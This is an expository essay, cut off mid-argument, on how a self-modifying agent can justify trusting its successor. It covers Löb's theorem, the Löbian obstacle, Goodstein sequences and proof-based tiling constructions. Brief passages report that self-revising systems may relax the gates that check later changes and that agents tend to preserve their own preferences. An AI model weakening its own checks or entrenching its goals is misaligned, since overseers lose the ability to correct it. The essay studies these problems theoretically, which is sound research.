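# Using one's present self to judge which future selves to trust

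## What it means for an agent to judge its own successor

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to the way it reasons, decides or values things. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, including people and some computer programs. Buying a better calculator extends what an agent can do, but it isn't self-modification because it leaves the agent's way of choosing mostly unchanged. Before modifying itself, an agent has to use its current abilities and values to decide whether to rely on a successor that may have different ones. Computer scientists came to this problem by considering programs that could improve their own code. Philosophers came to it by considering choices that change a person's tastes and commitments, as well as drugs and devices that might raise human abilities far above their present range.

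Suppose a program that manages a city's water supply can read and rewrite its own source code. It has written a new version of its planner that would look much further ahead than the current one, and it must now either install the new version or keep running the current one. Something similar already happens. As Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, many systems built on language models propose changes to their own code, prompts or trained weights, and an automated gate then accepts or rejects each change.

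Suppose a surgeon offers a woman named Ada a brain implant that would make her a far better reasoner. It might also change what she cares about, and nobody can tell her how.

### The successor and the definition of trust

When Ada decides whether to accept the implant, it helps to treat the agent that would exist afterwards as a successor that she can choose to build, even though in everyday speech it would still be Ada, only cleverer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defends this way of talking. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and so is its future self, which its present actions shape. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure that one's own goals stay the same. They note that the initial agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what to build, while the successor has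 all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. Once the implant is in, the Ada who weighed the offer has no further say.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent's history into agent-moments, each of which is the agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, when the trustor has the opportunity to modify the trustee and does not prefer to. This definition does not require warmth or confidence. A property "tiles" when agents that have it are not motivated to remove it, so that it repeats through time like a tile across a floor.

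Under this definition, an agent trusts a successor only relative to a particular set of possible modifications. Suppose the water program can adjust only how many days ahead the new planner looks, and it prefers the present setting. Then it trusts the new planner. If it could also edit the planner's objective, it might prefer to change that, and then it would no longer trust the planner. An agent that can alter nothing trivially trusts every successor, and adding options can remove trust but never create it. So the claim that an agent trusts its successors means little unless we know how it could have modified them. In one theorem of Demski and colleagues, each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, a restriction they describe as severe.

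### The present-self rule

An obvious policy for an agent in this position is the present-self rule, which permits a change only if the present agent can approve the agent that would result. The rule ignores whether the successor would be satisfied, which seems sensible, since a successor with altered values will probably be content with them. Approval is somewhat easier to give than trust. Ada can approve the implant if she prefers it to staying as she is, but she trusts the resulting Ada only if no available adjustment to the implant would suit her present self better.

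The rule requires approval for changing but not for staying the same. That distinction looks less natural in the formal model from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and colleagues, 2016), where every action combines something the agent does in the world with a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that will govern its next choice. An agent that leaves itself alone selects the policy it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by assuming that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, but it illustrates that declining to change is also a choice of successor. Ada, too, will be a somewhat different person in twenty years whether or not she sees the surgeon.

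A veto also has drawbacks, and Moser and colleagues prove that some are unavoidable for programs. No gate can always halt with a verdict, never approve a change that fails to be an improvement, and never reject one that is. The proof builds a candidate program that contains the gate's code, runs the gate on itself, and then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Letting the gate flip coins and err up to a third of the time does not make such a gate possible. If one caps how long each candidate may run and how many candidates there are, the gate can try them all and avoid both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but only as measured by the score within the cap.

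The theorem concerns a candidate built to defeat the gate, and it leaves open how often a gate errs on ordinary candidates. Ada's implant contains no copy of her judgement, but the same trade-off applies to her. A gate that rejects everything never approves a bad successor, so the present-self rule is interesting only if it lets some good changes through.

A program that revises itself may also change the gate that later revisions must pass. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a revised mechanism may relax the criteria for accepting later changes, so guarantees about one version need to be checked again for the next. It is still an open question how well such guarantees last over long sequences of updates in systems built on language models.

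### Proof and expected utility

To define "approve" exactly, researchers have mostly drawn on logic and decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant regard logic as the best available tool for thinking about self-reference and probability as the best for thinking about decisions, but they add that the two do not work together as well as one might think.

An agent that relies on proof approves a successor when it can prove that the successor will meet some standard. It does this in a formal system, which consists of a precise language, a stock of starting statements (axioms) and mechanical rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property,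 because a system whose only axiom is "Paris is in Spain" may be consistent but is not sound.

Decision theory works with degrees instead. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes the action:

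EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. Suppose Ada values staying as she is at 0, a successful implant at 100 and a disastrous one at −500. If her credence in success is 0.9, accepting has an expected utility of 90 − 50 = 40, and she should accept. At a credence of 0.8 the figure is 80 − 100 = −20, and she should refuse. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the method asks of her. She needs a credence for each outcome and a utility for each outcome, and the utilities are those of the Ada who has not had the operation.

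### Four doubts about a successor

An agent that withholds approval may do so on quite different grounds, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others untouched.

A successor might reason badly, and Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains why this worry is harder to dispel than the same worry about a single decision. An agent that takes one action on another's advice need only endorse the judgement behind that action, but an agent that delegates action in general has to affirm in advance that any judgement the other might make is correct. For example, a new planner that did well on ten thousand simulated days could still fail in a kind of flood that nobody simulated.

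Ada could be certain that the implant works and that her successor will reason superbly, and still have no idea what it would be like to think that way. Living with the implant may be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. Ada's difficulty then lies in the utilities, because she does not know what value to assign to that life. The water program seems to have no counterpart to this doubt, unless there is something it is like to be that program.

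A successor might want different things from the agent judging it. An agent that scores the future by its present utility function will give a low score to a successor that pursues something else. If their aims conflict, it will score a more competent successor even lower. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes in its technical research agenda that agents have by default an incentive to preserve their own preferences. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result: it is possible to build an agent that can modify itself in any way but will not do so. For the water program, this stability is desirable only if its objective was right to begin with. Ada's case is even less clear, since people sometimes hope to care about better things than they do now.

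Finally, the person who exists after the operation might not be Ada. If the operation in effect replaces her with someone cleverer who remembers her childhood, she has a reason to refuse even if the newcomer reasons well, lives happily and shares all her aims. Demski and Garrabrant treat the future self as one more part of the environment, which leaves little room for this doubt. A program whose only goal is to deliver clean water has no reason to care which program delivers it. Ada has some goals of that sort, but she presumably also wants to survive.

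### The Vingean principle

An agent cannot predict exactly what a successor smarter than itself will do. Several of these doubts would shrink if it could. MIRI's reasoning is that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. The agent must therefore reason about the successor in general terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

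The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have known its moves. They still had good reason to expect it to try to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* traces that expectation to the way Deep Blue searched the tree of possible games. The programmers understood what the search was for but could not say where it would lead. As a chess program gets stronger, an onlooker can be more confident of the result but less confident of the next move.

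With enough paper and enough centuries, a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and arrive at its move, so the principle applies only to prediction without that kind of aid. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that the principle may also fail in a simple, closed domain where the best play is already known, such as noughts and crosses. The capped gate of Moser and colleagues gets around it in a similar way, by running every candidate to the end of its allotted time. This works only if the checker has at least as much computation as it allows the candidate.

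Outside such cases, approval has to rest on general statements. The programmers of a chess machine can say that it will make the move its search rates highest, rather than that it will move the knight. People constantly do the same with their own futures. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone visiting a new city plans the driving route but not each step, and trusts a later self to fill in the rest. MIRI contrasts a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers can check rules one by one, but the general is useful largely because of strategies that nobody thought of beforehand.

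Ada is probably not in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. They wrote the search themselves, and the definition of winning at chess would stay the same however clever the program was. Ada has no source code to read, and her aims themselves might change. She could look at how earlier patients turned out, since one can often infer an agent's goal from the consequences of its past actions without being able to predict its next action. But track records are weaker evidence about clever agents than about bridges. In a research description for MATS, an AI safety training programme, Demski warns that intelligent agents can upset otherwise robust patterns, and refers to "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another.

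The principle also poses a problem for the expected-utility calculation. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so an agent that knew its successor's code and circumstances would already know everything the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, conclude that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle, and they turn to agents that use formal proofs. They think it unlikely that real agents would act on proof alone, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

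### What a "principled constraint" could be

Suppose Ada or the water program cannot approve the successor. Whether that rules the successor out depends on what kind of constraint the present-self rule is.

Approving of one's successor could be a requirement of rationality, so that an agent that installs a successor it cannot approve is incoherent, whatever it stands to gain. The closest idea in the technical literature comes from Demski and colleagues, who suggest that tiling can serve as a rationality condition. They say that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Their example is causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. It fails the condition in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has rewarded in advance those agents it expects to pass up a small sure gain. In this example, the agent distrusts a successor that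 decides exactly as it does, and the fault lies in how the agent decides now. This is a good argument for repairing the present agent, but a much weaker one for banning successors that differ from it.

On a more modest view, an agent's failure to approve a change is a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it. In this spirit, MIRI calls it "prudent" to make sure that a system uses appropriate caution in reasoning about its successors, and bases this advice on the stakes. But the stakes can also favor accepting a change. Ada might reasonably refuse the implant if she is healthy but accept it, despite the same doubts, if she is in the early stages of dementia.

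The last possibility is that an agent's failure to approve a successor may reflect only the form of approval it was looking for. The obvious candidate is the Löbian obstacle, the inability of an agent that relies on proof to certify the reasoning of a successor as strong as itself. MIRI raises the suspicion that such results are artefacts of formal logic, but replies that many of the obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics. Writing a decade later, Demski and colleagues are more hopeful, citing Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem, the source of the obstacle, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But their own proof needs a probability distribution that can reason about itself, which they list as a weakness, so moving from proof to probability does not entirely remove self-reference.

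## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot approve an equally strong successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask whether an agent that acts only on proof could approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It cannot, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, and this problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It arises even in what should be the easiest case, where the successor has the same goal, axioms and rules of inference, and perhaps only a faster processor.

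### The parent and the successor

The present agent (the parent) and its successor both reason in a formal system S and pursue a goal G. Each may perform an action b only after proving in S that b leads to G. Building the successor is an action, so the parent must first prove that building it leads to G.

The parent can read the successor's design. Suppose the design connects the successor's motors to a proof checker, so that nothing moves until the checker has accepted a proof. The parent can then establish, for every action b:

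(1) If the successor performs b, then S proves that b leads to G.

What it needs is slightly different:

(2) If the successor performs b, then b leads to G.

To get from (1) to (2), the parent needs one more premise for each b:

(3) If S proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.

This is an instance of the soundness schema, the family of statements "if this system proves X, then X is true". By the Vingean principle, the parent cannot predict which b a smarter successor will choose, so it cannot check only that b and needs (3) for every b at once.

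An invented game with money makes the gap easier to see. A program controls two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and both start at zero. If it sets them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, it earns $20. If it leaves both at zero, it earns nothing. Anything else costs $1,000. The parent could solve this puzzle itself (the numbers are 2 and 6), but suppose it would rather delegate. It designs a successor that searches for a suitable pair, writes the pair into the registers only after proving in S that doing so earns $20, and otherwise leaves them alone. The parent would like to reason as follows:

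1. The successor either leaves both registers at zero or writes some pair x and y.
2. If it leaves them at zero, it earns $0.
3. If it writes x and y, then S proves that writing x and y earns $20.
4. If S proves that writing x and y earns $20, then writing x and y earns $20.
5. So the successor earns $0 or $20, and never loses $1,000.

The first and third lines follow from the design, and the second from the rules of the game. The parent cannot make the inference in line 4. Take the pair 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15. The parent can prove that writing them would lose $1,000. But unless it runs the successor's whole search itself, it can rule out the successor writing them only by proving that S contains no proof of "3 × 5 = 12". That would also prove S consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and S cannot prove its own consistency. As far as the parent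 can prove, the successor might find a contradiction in arithmetic, deduce that 3 × 5 = 12, and lose the money.

In this puzzle, the parent could avoid needing line 4 by building a successor that calculates each pair's sum and product and writes the pair only if they are 8 and 12. S can prove that this calculation gives the right answer for every pair. But this works only where the parent already has a test for success. A successor that may act on anything it can prove is more useful, because it can rely on arguments the parent never thought of, but the parent needs the soundness schema to approve it.

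### Löb's theorem

The theorem is usually stated for Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal system of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. The symbol □X stands for the PA sentence "some number codes a PA proof of X". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □X, which can appear inside PA's proofs, from ⊢ X, our claim from outside PA that PA proves X. The soundness schema for PA is the family of sentences □X → X, read as "if □X, then X".

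In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence asserts its own provability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb answered with a more general result:

**If ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.**

Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so PA proves it. The theorem also holds for stronger systems whose axioms a program can list. Its converse is trivial, because if PA proves X, it also proves that any statement implies X. PA therefore proves exactly those instances of its soundness schema whose conclusions it can prove. The parent can derive line 4 for the pair 2 and 6, because it can prove that 2 and 6 work. If S is consistent, the parent cannot derive line 4 for 3 and 5, and therefore cannot derive it for all pairs.

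The derivation rests on three facts about provability, which logicians call the Löb conditions:

- If ⊢ X, then ⊢ □X. A proof is a finite object that a calculation can check, so whenever PA proves something, it can also prove that a proof exists.
- ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). PA can verify that joining a proof of "if X then Y" to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- ⊢ □X → □□X. PA can verify the first condition about itself.

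It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. For any X, Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → X). In English, L reads "if this sentence is provable, then X". Now suppose that ⊢ □X → X.

1. ⊢ L → (□L → X). If L holds, then what L asserts holds. This is one half of the definition of L.
2. ⊢ □(L → (□L → X)). PA has proved line 1, so by the first condition it also proves that line 1 is provable.
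3. ⊢ □L → □(□L → X). By the second condition, a proof of L together with the proof of line 1 would give a proof of □L → X.
4. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □X). This applies the second condition again, to the end of line 3. If L is provable, then a proof of □L is all that a proof of X still lacks.
5. ⊢ □L → □□L. By the third condition, if L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable.
6. ⊢ □L → □X. Line 5 supplies what was missing in line 4. If L is provable, so is X.
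7. ⊢ □X → X. This is the assumption, and no earlier line depends on it.
8. ⊢ □L → X. Lines 6 and 7 together give this. If L is provable, then X is true.
9. ⊢ L. Line 8 is exactly what L asserts, so by the other half of the definition PA has now proved L.
10. ⊢ □L. PA has proved L, so by the first condition it proves that L is provable.
11. ⊢ X. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Curry's paradox, an old puzzle in ordinary language, has the same structure. It uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Paris is in Spain". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it claims holds, and since it is true, Paris is in Spain. So if the sentence is true, Paris is in Spain. That is exactly what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Paris is in Spain. The paradox does not arise in PA because L refers to provability rather than truth, and PA cannot in general infer that a sentence is true from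 the fact that it is provable. The assumption in line 7 allows that inference for X, so the argument goes through.

Löb's theorem can also be useful. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let X be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify from the code that a proof of X would lead both programs to cooperate, which gives □X → X, and X follows by Löb's theorem. Here the proof helps cause the cooperation it predicts. A proof that writing 3 and 5 earns $20 would not change what 3 × 5 is, so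 the parent cannot establish line 4 in a similar way.

Actual programs cannot search through proofs forever. According to Levine, Andrew Critch has a bounded form of Löb's theorem and a matching version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length, and two copies of it cooperate once the limit is large enough. How large the limit must be is still an open problem. The self-referential argument therefore doesn't depend on unlimited computing power, although the amount it needs may matter a great deal in practice.

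### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let X be the falsehood "0 = 1". The soundness schema then gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. Levine treats it as the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is a falsehood.

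PA can carry out this reasoning about itself. Löb also showed that PA proves a formal version of his theorem, □(□X → X) → □X, and nLab's *Löb's theorem* derives the incompleteness result from that formula in a few lines. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore prove that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but proving this does not free the agent from the limit.

Even a proof that the successor is consistent would not be enough. By Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom creates no contradiction. A successor that used the enlarged system would never contradict itself, but it would believe something false about arithmetic and might act on it.

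### Why every chain of approvals ends

Suppose the parent reasons in S and wants a successor that reasons in a different system, S′. To use the argument above, the parent must prove that S′ is sound. If S′ contains everything in S, and the parent can verify this, then a proof that S′ is sound is also a proof that S is sound. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove every statement. A consistent parent can therefore use this argument only to approve successors that reason in a strictly weaker system.

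Strengthening the parent helps only with weaker successors. Adding a system S₀'s soundness schema to it as new axioms gives a stronger system, S₁. A parent that reasons in S₁ can complete line 4 for a successor that reasons in S₀. But S₁ cannot prove its own soundness schema, and adding that schema produces S₂, which has the same limitation. As Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, any enlarged system that could pass in general from "this enlarged system proves A" to A would be inconsistent, again by Löb's theorem.

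Logicians studied such towers long before anyone thought of self-modifying programs. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes how Alan Turing built one by repeatedly adding the statement that the system so far is consistent, and how Solomon Feferman later did the same with soundness schemas. Turing wanted to reduce incompleteness. Someone who accepts a system's axioms has good reason to accept that it is consistent, so adding that statement is principled, and the step can be repeated. Turing and Feferman moved up the tower to stronger systems, but a line of self-modifying agents can only move down to weaker ones. If the water program starts in S₅, it can approve a successor in S₄, which can approve one in S₃, and after five replacements the current program reasons in S₀. That program can approve only successors whose mathematics is even weaker.

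A chain of successors that starts at an infinite level still ends after finitely many steps. Let S_ω combine the axioms of all the finite levels. An agent using S_ω can prove that any finite level is sound, but it has to pick one for its successor. It can make the chain as long as it likes by picking a high enough level, such as S₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but the number of remaining steps is then finite. The same is true for higher infinite levels, because logicians index the levels with ordinals, numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

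This argument concerns chains that descend through such a tower, but not all formal systems are ordered so neatly. Walsh notes that one can contrive an infinite sequence of consistent systems in which each system's consistency implies the next one's, but not the reverse. All known examples use self-reference or similar tricks. The systems that arise in ordinary mathematics seem to have no infinite descents, and nobody has fully explained why. A parent needs more than its successor's consistency, so a contrived sequence is not yet an endless line of approved successors, but it suggests where a builder might look for one. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves that infinite descents disappear under a more demanding comparison. It considers moderately strong systems that are all sound for a certain class of statements about sets of numbers, and ranks one system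 above another when the first can prove that the second is sound for that class.

### What a weaker successor cannot prove

Descending one level is a real loss, even though S₀ may already contain all the mathematics an engineer would ever use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the loss with Goodstein sequences.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. Writing that term in powers of 3 in the same way, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches zero, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

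Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at zero. The proof pairs each term with an ordinal, which one obtains by replacing the current base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. For the sequence that begins with 4, the ordinals are:

ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, then ω²·2 + ω·2, ...

Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, since ω replaces the base either way, and subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the Goodstein sequence must stop too.

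The ordinals in this proof are all smaller than ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence ends, because that proof needs only the ordinals up to some fixed ordinal below ε₀. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends.

Michael Rathjen's *Goodstein revisited* (2014) connects this limit to Gödel's theorem. Gerhard Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce an endless descent, so if all descents below ε₀ end, PA has no proof of a contradiction. A more general form of Goodstein's result, in which the base may rise by more than one at each step, rules out such an endless descent. If PA could prove that general form, it could also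 prove its own consistency.

Let PA₁ be PA together with its soundness schema. PA can prove that, for every n, PA proves "the sequence starting at n ends". PA₁ adds that whatever PA proves about n is true of n, so PA₁ proves that the sequence ends for every n. This step requires the schema to cover statements that contain a variable. A schema restricted to complete sentences would give only the individual cases, which PA could already prove. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) credits Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy with the underlying result, that PA with a soundness schema of this kind proves induction up to ε₀.

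A parent that reasons in PA₁ could therefore start a machine whose safety depends on every Goodstein sequence ending. The successor it can approve, which reasons in PA, would have to leave the machine off because it could never prove the general statement that every sequence ends. Even with a much faster processor than its parent's, the successor could still be unable to justify some of its parent's actions.

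### Four aims for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four aims for a system that would overcome the obstacle. "Trust" here has a narrower meaning than in the general definition. An agent trusts a reasoner if the agent can accept a statement because that reasoner has proved it.

Their first aim is indefinitely tiling trust. A parent should be able to approve a successor whose system is as strong as its own, and that successor should be able to do the same, and so on without any loss of strength.

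The second aim, coherent quantified belief, concerns statements about all numbers. An agent that has proved "for every n, I can prove A of n" should also be able to prove "for every n, A of n". PA fails this test for Goodstein sequences. Weaver shows that every consistent system that contains PA, and whose axioms a program can list, must fail it somewhere. Let A of n be the statement "n does not code a proof in this system of 0 = 1". The system can prove that A of n is provable for every n, because if n does not code such a proof, a mechanical check establishes this, and if it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could then prove "for every n, A of n", it would have proved its own consistency. A solution can therefore achieve the second aim only in part.

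The third aim, reflective trust, is about an agent's confidence in proofs that it could produce but has not. Weaver imagines a machine that can easily show that a statement has a proof, and can even describe how to write it out, but the proof is astronomically long. The machine may act only once it has proved the statement itself, so it must first carry out an impossibly long computation whose result it already knows.

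The same problem arises with naturalistic trust, where an agent must decide whether to trust other reasoners in the world. Weaver's machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system as the machine itself. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine learns only that the statement is provable. Even if the assistant is perfectly reliable, the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line before acting on the statement, although it can already prove that the check will succeed.

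Weaver notes that a simple change would deal with these two cases. If a proof of a statement permits an action, a proof that the statement is provable would permit it too. The change does not help with the second aim, because a machine that knows it can prove every case of a general statement may still have no proof that the general statement is provable. It also leaves a gap that Weaver credits to Cameron Freer. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The action should be permitted in both cases, but the changed rule permits it only if the machine proves one of the halves.

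### How far the obstacle reaches

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will block AI. A program can rewrite itself without proving anything about the result, as many self-improving systems built on language models do. The theorem restricts one kind of justification, in which an agent accepts in advance everything its successor might prove.

Agents can also rely on proof in a more limited way. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes small self-modifying systems in which every proposed change must come with its own proof, which a trusted program called a kernel checks before the change takes effect. One system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), where each change may add new behaviour but must preserve what the system already did. The kernel accepted a change that made the previously meaningless expression "(2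 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4, and it rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Because the kernel checks each proof individually, it never has to assume that all future proofs will be sound. The obstacle would return if an agent wanted to replace the kernel with a successor that accepts changes on the strength of its own proofs.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes that the parent instead establish approximate trust over a limited period. That may well be enough for a system that people inspect regularly. It gives less assurance about a long line of successors, where small errors can accumulate.

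Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, give two reasons for studying agents that rely on proof even if nobody builds one. First, they expect self-improving systems to use some form of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. Second, they expect, as MIRI does, that systems that do not use formal proof will have similar difficulties. Their example is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle. It has another problem of self-reference, the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

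## Logical constructions that let a proof-based agent approve its successors

Löb's theorem stops a consistent agent from accepting everything that its own formal system proves, but doesn't rule out accepting everything that some other system proves. A successor that used the other system might be able to accept everything that a third system proves, and so on without end. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and other researchers around MIRI looked for sequences of systems that would allow this.

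### An endless list that collapses

The natural first attempt is an endless list of theories (a theory is a formal system with a particular set of axioms). Each theory contains Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema of the next theory:

Tₙ = PA + "if Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then X", for every sentence X

One theory "trusts" another if it can prove the other's soundness schema. In an infinite sequence of theories, T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on, and no theory seems to trust itself. An agent that reasons in T₀ could approve a successor that reasons in T₁, and the chain of successors would never end. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

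Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. They all follow the same pattern, so we can turn any T₀ proof of 0 = 1 into a T₁ proof of 0 = 1 by raising every index by one: where the old proof mentions T₁, the new one mentions T₂. PA can verify that this rewriting always works, so T₀ can prove the following:

1. If T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1, by the rewriting.
2. If T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, by the soundness schema.
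3. So T₀ does not prove 0 = 1.

T₀ has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to T₁ and every later theory.

### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff's construction keeps the list but makes each theory's trust depend on a condition C:

Tₙ = PA + "if C(n), then if Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then X", for every sentence X

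PA must be able to prove C for each number separately but unable to prove it for all numbers at once. The example in *Tiling Agents* is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF". ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory) is the usual foundation for mathematics and is much stronger than PA. To prove C(1,000) in PA, one only has to decode the number 1,000 and check that it is not such a proof. But proving C(n) for every n would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which PA cannot do if ZF is consistent.

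T₀ can prove C(0), so it trusts T₁. T₁ can prove C(1), so it trusts T₂, and the approvals continue forever. The argument against the first list fails here because raising every index by one also replaces C(0) with C(1), C(1) with C(2) and so on. To show that this is always safe, T₀ would have to know that all the conditions hold.

To see that the new list is consistent, suppose that T₀ proves something false. Then one of its axioms is false. PA's axioms are true, so the false axiom must have the form "if C(0), then if T₁ proves X, then X". This can be false only if C(0) is true and T₁ proves a false X. The same reasoning applied to T₁ shows that C(1) is true, then C(2), and so on, so ZF is consistent. This argument can be carried out in PA extended with a notion of truth for arithmetic. If T₀ contained a contradiction, the extended system could verify it and then prove that ZF is consistent.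 ZF could then prove this too, because it can prove everything about numbers that the extended system can. But ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so T₀ contains no contradiction.

However, T₀ proves the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to every theory on the list the assumption that C(n) holds for all n, the conditions are always met, and we are essentially back to the list that collapsed. A theory that becomes inconsistent when we add an assumption can prove that the assumption is false, so T₀ proves that C(n) fails for some n, meaning that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. An agent using T₀ could check a million numbers, confirm that none of them codes such a contradiction, and still be certain that some larger number does. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes such theories as consistent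 but unsound.

Of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four aims, the construction achieves indefinitely tiling trust. Each theory is somewhat weaker than the one before, but none falls below PA. Reflective and naturalistic trust work only one step down the list. An agent using T₀ can act on an assistant's report of a T₁ proof without checking it, but can't do this with a T₀ proof. The construction does badly on coherent quantified belief because the agent can prove C(n) for each number n but denies that C(n) holds for all of them.

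### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein's construction lets the parent and all its successors use the same theory. It is called parametric polymorphism, after a programming term for code that works in the same way whatever type of data it receives. The theory, Tκ, adds to PA a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for some whole number that the axioms never specify. It also has this axiom for every statement X:

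If κ > 0 and Tκ proves X(κ), then X(κ − 1).

A proof in Tκ supports a slightly weaker conclusion than it would under full trust. For example, if κ is not zero and Tκ proves that a dam will hold for κ days, the agent may conclude that the dam will hold for κ − 1 days.

Suppose the water program's goal is to keep the city safe for κ days, starting today. It wants to install a successor that takes over tomorrow and acts only after proving in Tκ that its action will keep the city safe for κ days from then. If κ is greater than zero, the axiom lets the program conclude that the city will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. The program can check directly that the city will be safe today, which makes κ days in all. If κ is zero, the goal requires nothing and is already met. The program can therefore approve the successor in both cases. Tomorrow the successor can approve its own successor in the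 same way, with the same theory and the same κ.

An induction shows that the axioms are true for every possible value of κ, and so that Tκ is consistent:

- If κ = 0, the new axioms are true automatically, because they apply only when κ > 0.
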